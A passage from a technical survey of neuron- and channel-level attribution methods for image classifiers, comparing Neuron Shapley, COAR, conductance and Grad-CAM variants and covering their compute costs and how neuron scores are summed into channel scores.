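2. Draw a random order of all the filters and a random batch of 128 images.
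3. Remove the filters in that order, one after another, without retraining. The drop in accuracy at each step is one sample of that filter's marginal contribution.
4. Stop when accuracy falls below a threshold, and count zero for every filter that is left.
5. Repeat with new orders and average the samples, but keep sampling only the filters that might still belong among the top 100.

The last step treats the search for the 100 filters with the largest values as a multi-armed bandit problem, like finding the best of many slot machines by playing them. The algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each filter's value and stops sampling a filter once its interval lies entirely above or below the current 100th-largest value. On SqueezeNet, a smaller network, this took about a tenth as many samples as plain sampling, and the two sets of values had a rank correlation of 0.988.

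The intervals are too wide to be much use for ordinary filters. One term in the formula for their width depends only on the number of samples and the chosen confidence level. After the 3,000 orders that Ghorbani and Zou ran on Inception-v3, this term alone is 0.23 percentage points of accuracy, while an average filter's share of the network's 74% accuracy is about 0.004 points. Ghorbani and Zou note that the bounds are pessimistic, and the SqueezeNet comparison supports this, but the method is meant to find the few most important filters, and its scores shouldn't be treated as reliable for all 17,216.

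Removing about 10% of the filters at random breaks Inception-v3 and triggers the early stop in step 4, so a filter gets credit only in the one order in ten where its turn comes before the collapse. Suppose two filters back each other up, and losing both costs 10 points of accuracy. A filter gets credit for those points only if its partner has already been removed and the network still works, which happens in about 1 order in 200. If losing either filter were enough to cost the 10 points, each would get the credit in about 19 orders in 200. The stopping rule doesn't cause this difference, because a broken network has no accuracy left to lose. In a fragile network, the Shapley value therefore mostly reflects removals from a nearly complete network, and redundant filters get much less than the equal split in the table would suggest.

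### What happened when they removed the top filters

Ghorbani and Zou computed Shapley values on half of the ImageNet validation images and tested them on the other half. Removing the 10 filters with the highest values cut the accuracy of Inception-v3 from 74% to 38%, removing 20 cut it to 8%, and removing 30 cut it to chance. Removing 20 random filters did not change the accuracy.

The random control is easy to beat, since 20 filters are only 0.1% of the network. Conductance is a better comparison, and it needed about twice as many filters as Neuron Shapley to reduce the network to guessing. Even this comparison favours Neuron Shapley, which samples the quantity that the test measures. Conductance divides up class scores, and Ghorbani and Zou averaged it over 100 images. Still, anyone who wants to know which channels a network can't do without should probably measure that directly, and Neuron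 Shapley needed to remove strikingly few of them, 20 out of 17,216.

More of the top 100 filters were in early layers, where they responded to things like white versus black or vertical stripes. This makes sense for a measure of overall accuracy, because every class depends on the early layers. To find filters that matter to one class, Ghorbani and Zou used the network's recall for that class as V and excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. These filters tended to be in later layers. One of the most important for "zebra" responded to diagonal stripes. For "dumbbell", one responded to the shape of a dumbbell and another to people with bare arms, who often appear in photographs of dumbbells.

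Removing the top 10 filters for "carousel" reduced recall to 20%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 8%. With filters chosen by conductance, recall was 64% and 40%. The class had only 25 test images, so a recall of 8% is two images.

They also trained a SqueezeNet with dropout, which switches off random filters during training and so encourages redundancy among filters. This network's Shapley values were closer to zero, and it withstood the removal of important filters better, although removing the top 30 still destroyed its performance.

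### Repairing a network by deleting channels

A channel with a negative Shapley value makes performance worse, so deleting it might improve the network. Ghorbani and Zou tested this on a SqueezeNet that detects gender in photographs of faces. It was 98% accurate on celebrities but only 54.7% accurate for black women in a second dataset, which has equal numbers of black and white women and men. They used accuracy on half of this dataset as V and removed the channels with the most negative values. On the other half, accuracy for black women rose to 81.9%, while accuracy on the celebrity photographs fell only slightly.

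The second repair dealt with adversarial attacks, which change an image in ways people can't see but make the network choose a wrong label. V was the attacker's success rate minus the accuracy on unaltered images, so a high Shapley value marks a filter that helps the attacker more than it helps the network. The table compares both repairs with the same repairs done using conductance.

| | Before | Neuron Shapley | Conductance |
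|---|---|---|---|
| Gender: accuracy over all four groups | 84.9% | 91.7% | 88.7% |
| Attack: success rate | nearly 100% | 0.1% | about the same |
| Attack: filters removed | 0 | 16 | 20 |
| Attack: accuracy on unaltered images | 74% | 67% | 53.2% |

The second repair is not a real defence because, as Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge, an attacker who knows which filters are missing can design a new attack on the repaired network. But attacks designed on other networks became less effective, and their success rates fell by 37% on average.

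The gender result is more useful, because it needed no retraining and only a modest set of labelled faces. It also depends on V being a property of a dataset, since unfairness between groups doesn't exist in a single prediction. A method that explains one photograph at a time has to be averaged or adapted before it can be used to find the channels responsible.

*Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) later applied the same idea to testing networks for errors. It calls neurons with a Shapley value above a threshold "excitable" and treats them as most responsible for changes in a prediction.

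### COAR

Shah and colleagues start from a slightly different question: if someone removed this particular set of filters, what would the network output? COAR, short for component attribution via regression, answers it with a linear model for each image. If R is the set of removed filters, the model predicts the score

$$\hat{S}(R) = b + \sum_{i \notin R} w_i$$

The coefficient w_i is the attribution of filter i, and b is a constant. To find them, one removes a random set of filters, records the score, repeats these steps many thousands of times, and fits the coefficients and the constant by least squares. Shah and colleagues remove a filter by setting its weights to zero. They record the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. If the correct class is labrador at 12.0 and the highest other class is poodle at 10.0, the margin is 2.0.

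A filter's weight is close to the average effect of removing it when a random share of the other filters is also missing. If each run removes 5% of the filters, removing one of two redundant floppy-ear detectors matters only in the 5% of runs where the other is also missing, so each gets a weight of about 0.05. Two filters that help only together get 0.95 each. If each run removed half of the filters, all four would get 0.5, the same as their Shapley values. COAR's weights at 5% are therefore much closer to the effects of removing one filter at a time than to Shapley values.

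Shah and colleagues tested COAR on three networks. In the vision transformer, the components are rows of weight matrices instead of filters.

| Network | Dataset | Components | Removed in each run | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 2,306 | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 22,720 | 5% | 100,000 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 82,944 | 5% | 200,000 |

In ResNet-50, each run removed 1,136 filters at once.

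### The comparison with older methods

To test the weights, Shah and colleagues removed new random sets of components and calculated the correlation between the predicted and actual margins for each image. They compared COAR with four other ways of choosing the weights. Single removal takes out one component at a time from the intact network. Gradient times parameter estimates the same effect from a gradient, much as activation times gradient does, but for a change in the filter's weights. The other two are conductance and internal influence, both computed with Captum. These are the average correlations over the test images:

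| Method | ResNet-18, 10% removed | ResNet-50, 5% removed | ViT-B/16, 5% removed | ResNet-50, 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal influence | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Conductance | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Gradient × parameter | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Single removal | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| COAR | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.48 |

COAR has a large built-in advantage because Shah and colleagues fitted its weights to the same kind of removal they used in the test. This advantage is a little smaller in the last column, where they fitted the weights with 5% of the filters missing and tested them with 10% missing. COAR's correlation fell from 0.65 to 0.48, while single removal's fell from 0.34 to 0.10. A filter's effect in the intact network seems to be a poor guide to its effect when two thousand other filters are missing.

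COAR did better than single removal even with fewer runs. It needed only 20,000, a fifth of its original 100,000, while single removal needs 22,720 to cover every filter in ResNet-50. Each COAR run provides some information about every filter, rather than about only one as in single removal.

The result for conductance is harder to explain. Its correlation was 0.79 in the GoogLeNet test, but there Dhamdhere and colleagues removed only top-ranked filters, one at a time. Here the scores of all the filters have to add up across 49 layers. Conductance divides the whole score again in every layer, so an early layer with few filters gives each of them a large share. The black-image baseline is also very different from setting weights to zero. Shah and colleagues don't separate these possible causes, but the correlation of 0.00 means that the sum of conductances does not predict the effect of this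 kind of removal in ResNet-50.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns channels. One exception is a small fully connected network for CIFAR-10, where the 3,072 components are neurons and COAR reached a correlation of 0.85. That network had only 56% accuracy and a single hidden layer, so there was less opportunity for complicated interactions among neurons.

### Editing a network with COAR

Testing on random removals can miss errors about redundant filters. Suppose COAR gives two redundant filters a weight of 0.05 each, and so predicts that removing both will lower the score by 0.1, when the true drop is 1. A random removal of 5% of the filters includes both only once in 400 runs on average, so the error barely affects the correlation, but it would matter to someone who removed those two filters on purpose.

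The editing experiments are more convincing because they remove chosen filters. Shah and colleagues took a few target images, whose margins they wanted to change, and a few reference images, which they wanted to leave alone. They used a t-test to compare each filter's average weight on the two groups, then removed the filters with the most extreme results.

| Aim of the edit | Components removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
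|---|---|---|---|
| Forget the class "chain-link fence" | 8 | 66% | 20% |
| Recognise waterbirds photographed on land | 210 | 64% | 83% |
| Recognise blond hair on men | 26 | 47% | 85% |
| Ignore a blue square planted in the training data | 25 | 37% | 84% |
| Ignore misleading words added to images | 300 | 51% | 89% |

The first three edits were to ResNet-50, the fourth to ResNet-18 and the last to a vision transformer. In another edit, removing three filters from ResNet-50 corrected its misclassification of a ballpoint pen as a keyboard. Shah and colleagues could correct every misclassified ImageNet validation image this way, using a separate edit for each, with a median loss in overall accuracy of at most 0.2%. More than a quarter of the filters removed for these corrections came from the last convolutional layers of the network's final three blocks. The class-specific results of Neuron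 Shapley also pointed to later layers.

The edits have side effects. The one for blond men lowered accuracy on the whole test set by 5%. The pen edit changed the margins of other images, raising some by more than 3 and lowering those of several crosswords by more than 5. Shah and colleagues say deletion is probably not the best way to edit a network, and present the experiments as a test of the attributions. The results are good evidence that the weights pick out useful filters, but weaker evidence that the weights themselves are accurate, since an edit can succeed if the right filters merely rank near the top.

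### Is a linear model good enough?

A linear model assumes that each filter adds the same amount whichever other filters are missing, which is plainly false for a deep network. Shah and colleagues call this misspecification "evident" but argue that the predictions are accurate anyway. That argument is reasonable for the correlations of about 0.75. It is less convincing for ResNet-50, where a correlation of 0.65 means that the linear model accounts for only about 42% of the variation in the margin. Some of the rest is presumably due to interactions between filters.

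Shah and colleagues also report that weights fitted with 5% of the filters missing better predict the effects of small removals, while weights fitted with 10% missing better predict the effects of large ones. If the effects were additive, both sets of runs would give the same weights. They conclude that a linear model may not be expressive enough and suggest trying decision trees or kernel methods.

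Others have made the same criticism. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey, notes that COAR abstracts away the relationships between components. *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics* (2026) argues for adding terms for groups of components. Terms for pairs may not be enough, because strong links between each pair of three components could come from three separate effects or from one effect that needs all three.

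GPT-2 small, the language model with backup attention heads, shows how large the problem can be. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that removing its three main heads for a certain task lowered the model's margin by 0.28. Removing those three and eight backups together lowered it by 1.30, almost twice the 0.67 obtained by adding up the eleven separate effects. A regression on random removals of a small share of heads would rarely include this combination. Neuron Shapley has no linear model to misspecify, but it also gives each filter a single number, and adding up those numbers to predict the effect of removing a group would run into the same problem.

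### What a zeroed filter puts out

The other main objection concerns batch normalisation, which in ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 still shifts the output of a filter with zero weights. In a trained network it turns the filter's output z into

$$\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

where μ and σ are the filter's mean and standard deviation, recorded during training, and γ and β are learned constants. Setting the filter's weights to zero makes z zero, but the result is then β − γμ/σ. With the invented values γ = 1, μ = −1, σ = 2 and β = 0.3, this is 0.8. If a ReLU comes next, the following layer receives 0.8 at all positions, on every image.

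If μ is close to zero, the constant is close to β, the filter's average output after normalisation, so zeroing the filter's weights is more like replacing its output with the mean than with zero. COAR's weights for these networks therefore mix different kinds of replacement, depending on each filter's constants, and aren't directly comparable with the effects of setting a channel's activations to zero.

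Shah and colleagues don't discuss batch normalisation, but they do say that COAR is only meant to predict the effect of the chosen ablation. This is a fair defence of the correlations, since the tests used the same ablation as the fitting, but it doesn't justify reading a weight as the importance of what the filter detected in the photograph.

Deliberately replacing a removed filter's output with its mean, as Neuron Shapley does, avoids the arbitrary constant. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best fixed replacement if the rest of the network is roughly linear and damage is measured by squared error. Otherwise, it can be arbitrarily bad. The rest of the network is unlikely to be close to linear when hundreds of other filters are also missing.

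Shah and colleagues also tried a gentler intervention on ResNet-18, halving the activations of the chosen filters instead of zeroing their weights. The correlation between predicted and actual margins was above 0.75 for most removals of between 1% and 40% of the filters. The new regression weights were similar to the original ones and could predict the effects of the original ablation. One would expect this if the network responds roughly in proportion to the size of the change. Ahmad and colleagues similarly describe replacing activations in language models with zero, the mean or another input's value as different doses of the same intervention. However, halving and zeroing both weaken a filter's signal, so their agreement in one small network is little evidence about replacements that can strengthen it, such as activations from another image.

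## What each method costs for neurons and for channels

Neuron Shapley and COAR run a network many thousands of times, while activation times gradient needs only one forward pass and one backward pass. Scoring neurons instead of channels takes far more computation with Neuron Shapley and COAR, but it adds no passes to a gradient method.

### Counting passes

A forward pass (F) computes the class scores from an image, and a backward pass (B) computes the gradients of one of those scores. The table counts the passes for one photograph and one target score in the last block of ResNet-50. It excludes the run on a black image, which can be reused for every photograph, and the run of the intact network, which is the baseline for removal.

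| Method | 100,352 neurons | 2,048 channels |
|---|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 1 F + 1 B | 1 F + 1 B |
| DeepLIFT or LRP | 1 F + 1 B | 1 F + 1 B |
| Conductance or internal influence, 50 steps | 50 F + 50 B | 50 F + 50 B |
| Conductance split by pixel, 50 steps | 50 F + about 5 million B | 50 F + about 102,000 B |
| Removal, one unit at a time | 100,352 F | 2,048 F |
| Shapley values, for each random order | 100,352 F | 2,048 F |
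| COAR, at 4.4 runs per unit | about 440,000 F | about 9,000 F |

The last row assumes the ratio that Shah and colleagues used for ResNet-50, which was 100,000 runs for 22,720 filters, or about 4.4 runs per filter. They used only 2.4 runs per component for their vision transformer, so the two numbers in that row are rough.

Gradient and propagation methods take about the same compute for neurons as for channels, because a backward pass has to go through every neuron in a layer to reach the layers below. A channel's score is normally the sum of its 49 neurons' scores, so it takes only some extra additions once those are computed. Research on language models relies on the same property. GPT-2 small has around 10,000 connections between components, according to *Beyond Patching* (2026), and testing them individually takes one forward pass each. According to *Attribution Patching Outperforms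 Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), estimating all the effects from gradients takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many connections there are.

Removal has no such shortcut, because each run measures one change. Removing every neuron in the last block, one at a time, therefore takes 49 times as many runs as removing every channel. The factor is larger in earlier layers, which have more positions. The first block of ResNet-50 outputs 256 channels of 56 × 56 neurons, so the factor there is 3,136. All 16 blocks together output 15,104 channels and about 5.5 million neurons.

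Counting full passes overstates the computation needed for removal in late layers, since one can store a block's activations and rerun only the layers after it. After the last block, this takes very little computation. Removal also compares better when there are many target scores, because one run with a channel missing gives the change in all 1,000 class scores, whereas a backward pass covers a single target. Explaining every class would take 1,000 backward passes, which is not much less computation than the 2,048 forward passes for removing each channel separately.

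Gradient methods lose much of their advantage when every unit needs its own pixel heatmap, because conductance then requires a backward pass for each neuron at each step. A channel requires only one backward pass per step, because the pass can start from all 49 of its neurons together, with each neuron weighted by its gradient.

### The price of sampling

The Neuron Shapley experiment on Inception-v3 took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each, even though it scored channels rather than neurons. Scoring neurons would multiply the number of runs, and a single neuron usually has a much smaller effect than its channel, so its effect is harder to distinguish from sampling noise. This helps explain why researchers apply sampling methods to filters. But the computation required doesn't rule out neurons altogether. COAR handled 82,944 components in a vision transformer, almost as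 many as the neurons in the last block of ResNet-50. Sampling all 5.5 million neurons would be much harder.

Ghorbani and Zou say that conductance takes about as much computation as Neuron Shapley. They count 46 million gradient computations and 19 hours for conductance, against 45 million forward passes and 21 hours for their own method. The conductance count is so high largely because their implementation computed each filter's conductance separately. With the same 50 steps and 100 images, the faster formula from Shrikumar and colleagues would need about 5,000 forward and backward passes for all 17,216 filters, about 9,000 times fewer.

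The 45 million figure is also hard to reconcile with their description of the experiment. With 3,000 random orders, most of them involving no more than about 1,500 removals, they would have measured accuracy about 4.5 million times, each time on 128 images.

### Runtimes measured in 2026

Melander and colleagues timed integrated gradients for hidden neurons and a normalised version of activation times gradient. They scored 16 layers of ResNet-50 for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using one NVIDIA RTX 6000 GPU. They also tested Gemma-3n, a language model with 5.44 billion parameters, on several older GPUs.

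| | Activation × gradient | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, one image | 93 ms | 293 ms |
| ResNet-50, 50,000 images | 1.3 hours | 4.1 hours |
| Gemma-3n, one input of 128 tokens | 720 ms | 8 seconds |

Ten steps require ten times as many passes as one step, but on ResNet-50 they took only about three times as long. If each image takes a fixed overhead plus an equal time for each step, the overhead is about 71 ms and each step takes about 22 ms. Fifty steps would then take about 1.2 seconds per image, or 16 hours for the whole set. On Gemma-3n, ten steps took 11 times as long as one, close to the tenfold increase in passes, presumably because the overhead takes up a smaller share of the time in a large model.

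These timings also give a rough estimate for removal. If a forward pass takes 10 ms, removing the last block's channels one at a time takes 20 seconds per image, and removing its neurons one at a time takes 17 minutes. For 50,000 images on one GPU, without any of the savings described here, that is 12 days for the channels and 19 months for the neurons.

### Batching

Running time isn't proportional to the number of passes, because a GPU can process many images at once. The steps of an integral don't depend on each other, so they can go in a single batch, as Sundararajan and colleagues suggest. One backward pass from the sum of the batch's target scores then gives the correct gradient for each image, since no image affects another's score.

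Removals can also be run in batches. A batch can hold 256 copies of the labrador photograph, each with a different unit set to zero, so the channels take 8 batches and the neurons take 392. This works only if one overwrites activations. Setting a filter's weights to zero, as COAR does, changes the network for the whole batch, so the batch must consist of different photographs with the same filters missing. In either case, batching saves time but doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic, which is still 49 times as much for the neurons as for the channels.

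### How many steps are enough

Users of conductance control the amount of computation mainly through the number of steps. In the last block of ResNet-50, one step is enough because the gradients are constant and the changes in activation add up exactly. Earlier layers need more. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) compared step counts for pixel attribution on ImageNet photographs against a 300-step reference and chose 128 steps for the classifier AlexNet. The ResNet-50 timings use ten steps, which is few by that standard.

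The completeness check shows when there are too few steps. For example, if ten steps give a total of 10.6 for the labrador instead of 11.5, the total is 8% too low and more steps are needed.

However, errors in opposite directions can cancel in the total. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) calculated integrated gradients exactly for the pixels of CIFAR-10 images and found that the usual approximation had an average error of 25% to 45% on three networks. A stricter test is to double the number of steps and see whether the individual scores change.

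Errors can also cancel within a channel, so a step count that works for channel scores may be too low for neuron scores. In that case, accurate neuron scores take more computation than channel scores.

### Storing the scores

Neuron scores always take more space, even when they take no more passes. For 50,000 images and four bytes per score, the last block of ResNet-50 needs

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{neurons:}\quad & 100{,}352 \times 50{,}000 \times 4 \approx 20\ \text{GB} \\
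\text{channels:}\quad & 2{,}048 \times 50{,}000 \times 4 \approx 0.4\ \text{GB}
\end{aligned}
$$

For all 16 blocks, the neuron scores take up about 1.1 TB and the channel scores about 3 GB. An ordinary laptop can hold the channel scores in memory, but probably not the neuron scores.

Storing scores for all 1,000 classes would take 1,000 times as much space, or 20 TB for the last block's neurons and 410 GB for its channels. Melander and colleagues avoided this by explaining only the highest class score for each image.

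Another option is to keep only the 100 highest-scoring neurons for each image. With four bytes for the score and four for the neuron's index, this takes 40 MB. But any channel totals computed later will omit the discarded scores.

### Scoring first, removing afterwards

Gradients take little compute and removal is exact, so it makes sense to combine them. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, describe a two-stage procedure for language models. They estimate every component's effect from gradients and rank the components by the absolute value of the estimate. They then work down the list, replacing one component at a time and measuring the actual effect. Measuring every component this way would be impractical in the largest models. Chinchilla 70B, for example, has 2.7 billion neurons on a 1,024-token prompt, counting each position separately. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution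 Patching Lies*, describe this kind of shortlisting as normal practice.

For the last block of ResNet-50, scoring the units takes one forward and one backward pass, and removing a shortlist of 100 units one at a time takes another 100 forward passes. That is about a thousandth of the passes needed to remove every neuron, and a twentieth of those needed to remove every channel. Shortlisting takes the same number of passes for neurons as for channels, so it largely solves the problem of how many passes neuron removals need. Dhamdhere and colleagues used an early version of this in vision when they removed only the top-ranked filters in their GoogLeNet test.

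The removals can correct an estimate that is too high, but they can't recover a unit that never reached the shortlist. Gradients can miss a neuron that acts through an inactive ReLU, and Kramár and colleagues found that similar flat regions caused many of the misses in language models. Other misses occurred because a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancelled its effect through later layers, so a small error in the estimate of either effect could hide a large total effect.

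To reduce the second problem, they repeat the estimate once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values. This requires one extra backward pass per layer. They also replace random groups of low-ranked components. If replacing a group has a large effect, something important is probably missing from the shortlist. Two large effects in the same group could still cancel, so the test needs many random groups.

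Zhang and Wang instead correct doubtful estimates with second derivatives, which reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B. They estimate that integrated gradients takes about 25 GPU-days per task on models of this size, because their version integrates separately for each component. Their correction wouldn't help with ResNet-50, because second derivatives are zero in a ReLU network except at the corners. It is simpler there to remove the doubtful unit, which takes one forward pass and gives the exact effect.

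### The reader's time

Someone also has to interpret the scores. At one minute per unit, looking at all 2,048 channels would take 34 hours, and all 100,352 neurons would take about 42 working weeks. Ghorbani and Zou, who use "neurons" to mean channels, remark that the study of individual neurons is "often ad-hoc" because there are so many to choose from.

Ranking makes manual inspection manageable, at least for channels. A person can easily inspect the top ten or so channels, and could inspect a few hundred over several days.

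A ranking of neurons is less useful because it can list the same detector many times. If the labrador's ears cover six positions, the top 20 neurons may come from only three or four channels. It is quicker to work out what each channel detects, then view its 49 neuron scores as a small map over the photograph.

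## Adding neuron scores up to a channel score

A map of 49 neuron scores is easy to read for one channel and one photograph, but comparing 2,048 channels over thousands of photographs requires a single number per channel, usually the sum of its neuron scores. For methods with completeness, summing keeps the layer's total correct. However, positive and negative scores can cancel, so a channel with large effects in several places can have a total near zero.

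### Channel sums keep completeness

If C[x, y, k] is the attribution of one neuron in channel k, the channel's score is

$$C_k = \sum_{x,y} C[x,y,k]$$

and the scores of all the channels add up to

$$\sum_k C_k = \sum_{x,y,k} C[x,y,k] = S - S^0$$

where S⁰ is the target score at the baseline. This follows because each neuron belongs to exactly one channel and the order of addition doesn't matter. The proof that a layer's conductances add up to the change in the score therefore covers its channels too. The effects of single removals don't have this property, because of redundancy.

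In *Leveraging Model Interpretability and Stability to increase Model Robustness*, Wu, Michel and Briot (2019) used conductance summed over each channel to detect a classifier's mistakes. They computed these sums for the 2,048 channels in the last convolutional layer of Inception-v3, then trained a small network to predict from them whether Inception-v3's prediction was wrong. For one subset of ImageNet classes, the detector ranked a random wrong prediction above a random correct one 94% of the time on validation images.

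An example from a slightly earlier layer shows why this can work. Inception-v3 labelled one photograph of a matchstick and one of an orange as "matchstick", with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.991. One channel's conductance averaged 1.62 on images that the network correctly labelled "matchstick", but only 0.25 on images that it mislabelled "matchstick". The orange's score was also spread more evenly over the channels. Wu and colleagues didn't try the detector on neuron scores, so it is unclear whether the sums discarded anything useful.

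### What a signed sum hides

Suppose a channel in an early layer responds to fine vertical lines. In the labrador photograph, it fires on the dog's fur, where it raises the score by 5, and on a fence, where it lowers the score by 5. Its total is 0, the same as a channel that didn't fire. The table compares three ways of adding up the scores, using two neurons per channel.

| Neuron scores | Signed sum | Sum of absolute values | Positive sum, negative sum |
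|---|---|---|---|
| +5, −5 | 0 | 10 | 5, −5 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| +6, −3 | 3 | 9 | 6, −3 |
| +2, +1 | 3 | 3 | 3, 0 |

The signed sum of 0 in the top row is correct for the whole channel if the effects of the neurons add up, because setting the whole channel to zero then leaves the score unchanged. The sum is misleading only about parts of the channel, since setting just the neurons located on the fence to zero would raise the score by 5. Signed sums therefore suit questions about whole channels, such as which filters to delete.

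Summing absolute values measures how much a channel's neurons contributed, but not whether they raised or lowered the output. It also loses completeness. The four channels in the table have a signed total of 6 but an absolute total of 22.

Summing absolute values also lets small errors accumulate. Suppose the true scores in a channel are all zero, but the method gives each of the 49 neurons a score of 0.1 or −0.1 at random. The signed sum is typically about 0.7, because most of the errors cancel, while the absolute sum is 4.9. In the first block of ResNet-50, with 3,136 positions, the same errors would give a signed sum of about 5.6 and an absolute sum of about 314. Ranking channels by absolute sums can therefore favour channels with noisy scores over channels that matter.

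Keeping separate positive and negative sums avoids most of this trade-off. Adding them gives the signed sum, and subtracting the negative sum from the positive one gives the absolute sum. This doubles the storage needed for channel scores, but that seems worthwhile because it shows whether a score of 3 came from +2 and +1 or from +6 and −3.

None of the three sums shows where the scores were, or whether they came from one neuron or many. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes the resulting problem in language models, where the positions are tokens. A connection with the highest score at one token can rank below connections with moderate scores at many tokens. Similarly, an image channel with a single neuron score of 3 would rank below one that scores 0.1 at all 49 positions, totaling 4.9. Reporting the largest neuron score next to the sum would show this difference.

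How much the neuron scores in a channel cancel when added depends on the layer. In the last block of ResNet-50, they don't cancel at all if the baseline is zero, because the activations are never negative and the 49 neurons of a channel share one gradient, which gives their scores the same sign. In earlier layers, a neuron's gradient depends on its position, so scores in the same channel can have opposite signs and cancel.

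*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured cancellation in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. On a task of copying tokens, it scored each connection between components separately at each token position. The signed sums over positions were 87% to 93% of the sums of absolute values, so 7% to 13% cancelled.

Cancellation could be much greater in a vision network, where a channel in an early layer can have thousands of active positions. In the copying task, only five positions had nonzero scores, and one of them accounted for 64% to 74% of the absolute total, which left little to cancel.

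### Grad-CAM averages before multiplying

Grad-CAM, one of the most popular ways to explain an image classifier, also works with channels but doesn't add up neuron scores. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, in *Grad-CAM*, first average the gradient over each channel, then use the average as a weight for the channel's activations:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A[x,y,k]}, \qquad L[x,y] = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k\, A[x,y,k]\Big)$$

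Here Z is the number of positions. The ReLU discards positions where the evidence is against the class, and L is the resulting heatmap.

Selvaraju and colleagues call α_k a "neuron importance weight", although it belongs to a whole channel. It is an average gradient, not a share of the score, so a channel whose activations are all zero on the photograph can still have a large weight. To compare Grad-CAM with neuron scores, one has to multiply α_k by the channel's activations.

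For example, a channel might have two positions, with activations of 2 and 1 and gradients of +1 and −1. Activation times gradient gives the neurons scores of 2 and −1, which add up to 1. Grad-CAM averages the gradients first and gets (1 − 1) / 2 = 0, so the channel adds nothing to the map at either position. But if the class score is linear in these activations, removing the channel would lower it by 1.

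The difference has an exact form. Writing g for the gradient and a bar for an average over positions,

$$\sum_{x,y} A\,g = Z\,\bar A\,\bar g + Z\,\mathrm{cov}(A, g)$$

The left side is the sum of the neuron scores. The first term on the right is the channel's total in the Grad-CAM map before the ReLU. Grad-CAM leaves out the second term, which is the part of the channel's contribution that depends on where it is active. The covariance in this term is positive if the channel tends to be more active where its gradient is higher. In the example, the first term is 2 × 1.5 × 0 = 0 and the second is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

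This part is zero if the gradient is the same at every position, as it is when the network averages each channel and then applies a linear layer. Every neuron in channel k then has the gradient w_k / Z, so the channel's average gradient is also w_k / Z. Grad-CAM and activation times gradient therefore both give the floppy-ear neuron in the last block of ResNet-50 a score of 0.06.

*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) proves this equivalence for any network with such an ending, including ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets. Except for a constant factor that disappears when software rescales the map, both maps also match the one from CAM, an older method that uses the weights w_k directly.

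The choice of method therefore matters mainly for earlier layers and for networks with different final layers. Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM mostly on AlexNet and VGG-16. In both, fully connected layers follow the convolutional ones and can give each position its own weight.

### HiResCAM and LayerCAM multiply neuron by neuron

HiResCAM, the alternative that Draelos and Carin propose, multiplies each activation by its own gradient before adding anything up:

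$$H[x,y] = \sum_k \frac{\partial S}{\partial A[x,y,k]}\; A[x,y,k]$$

Activation times gradient scores each neuron by multiplying its activation by its gradient. Adding these scores over all positions in a channel gives the channel score. HiResCAM adds them over the channels at each position to make a heatmap. Activation times gradient is easy to confuse with Grad-CAM, which averages the gradient over positions before multiplying. Melander and colleagues, for example, cite the Grad-CAM paper for activation times gradient.

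Grad-CAM multiplies a channel's activations by the same weight at every position, and that weight can be positive or negative. If a channel for fine lines counts toward "labrador" on the fur, it must therefore also count toward it on the fence. With HiResCAM, the channel can count toward "labrador" at one position and against it at the other.

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact at the last convolutional layer if only one fully connected layer follows. The score is then

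$$S = b + \sum_{x,y,k} w[x,y,k]\; A[x,y,k]$$

The gradient of each neuron is its weight, so the neuron scores are exactly the terms the network adds up. Draelos and Carin acknowledge that neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM has this guarantee when the network has two or more fully connected layers with ReLUs between them.

In *LayerCAM*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues also use a separate gradient for each neuron, but for a different reason. They wanted sharper object outlines than the last layer's coarse grid can provide, so they combined maps from several layers. *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation* (2023) contrasts LayerCAM's local weights with Grad-CAM's averages and describes LayerCAM as better suited to shallow layers.

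However, *MetaCAM* (2023), which presents a method for combining such maps, explains that LayerCAM uses only positive gradients. LayerCAM replaces negative gradients with zero, and activations are never negative after a ReLU, so a channel's total is the sum of its neurons' positive activation-times-gradient scores. This total can't show that a channel counted against the labrador.

The name "Grad-CAM" doesn't always refer to the same calculation. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) reports that some implementations average only the positive gradients, as the variant Grad-CAM++ in effect does. The table shows each method's result, before any final ReLU, for the example with activations 2 and 1 and gradients +1 and −1.

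| Method | Weights at the two positions | Scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation × gradient, as in HiResCAM | 1, −1 | 2, −1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM, positive gradients only | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 | 1.5 |
| LayerCAM | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 2 |

### The evidence for HiResCAM

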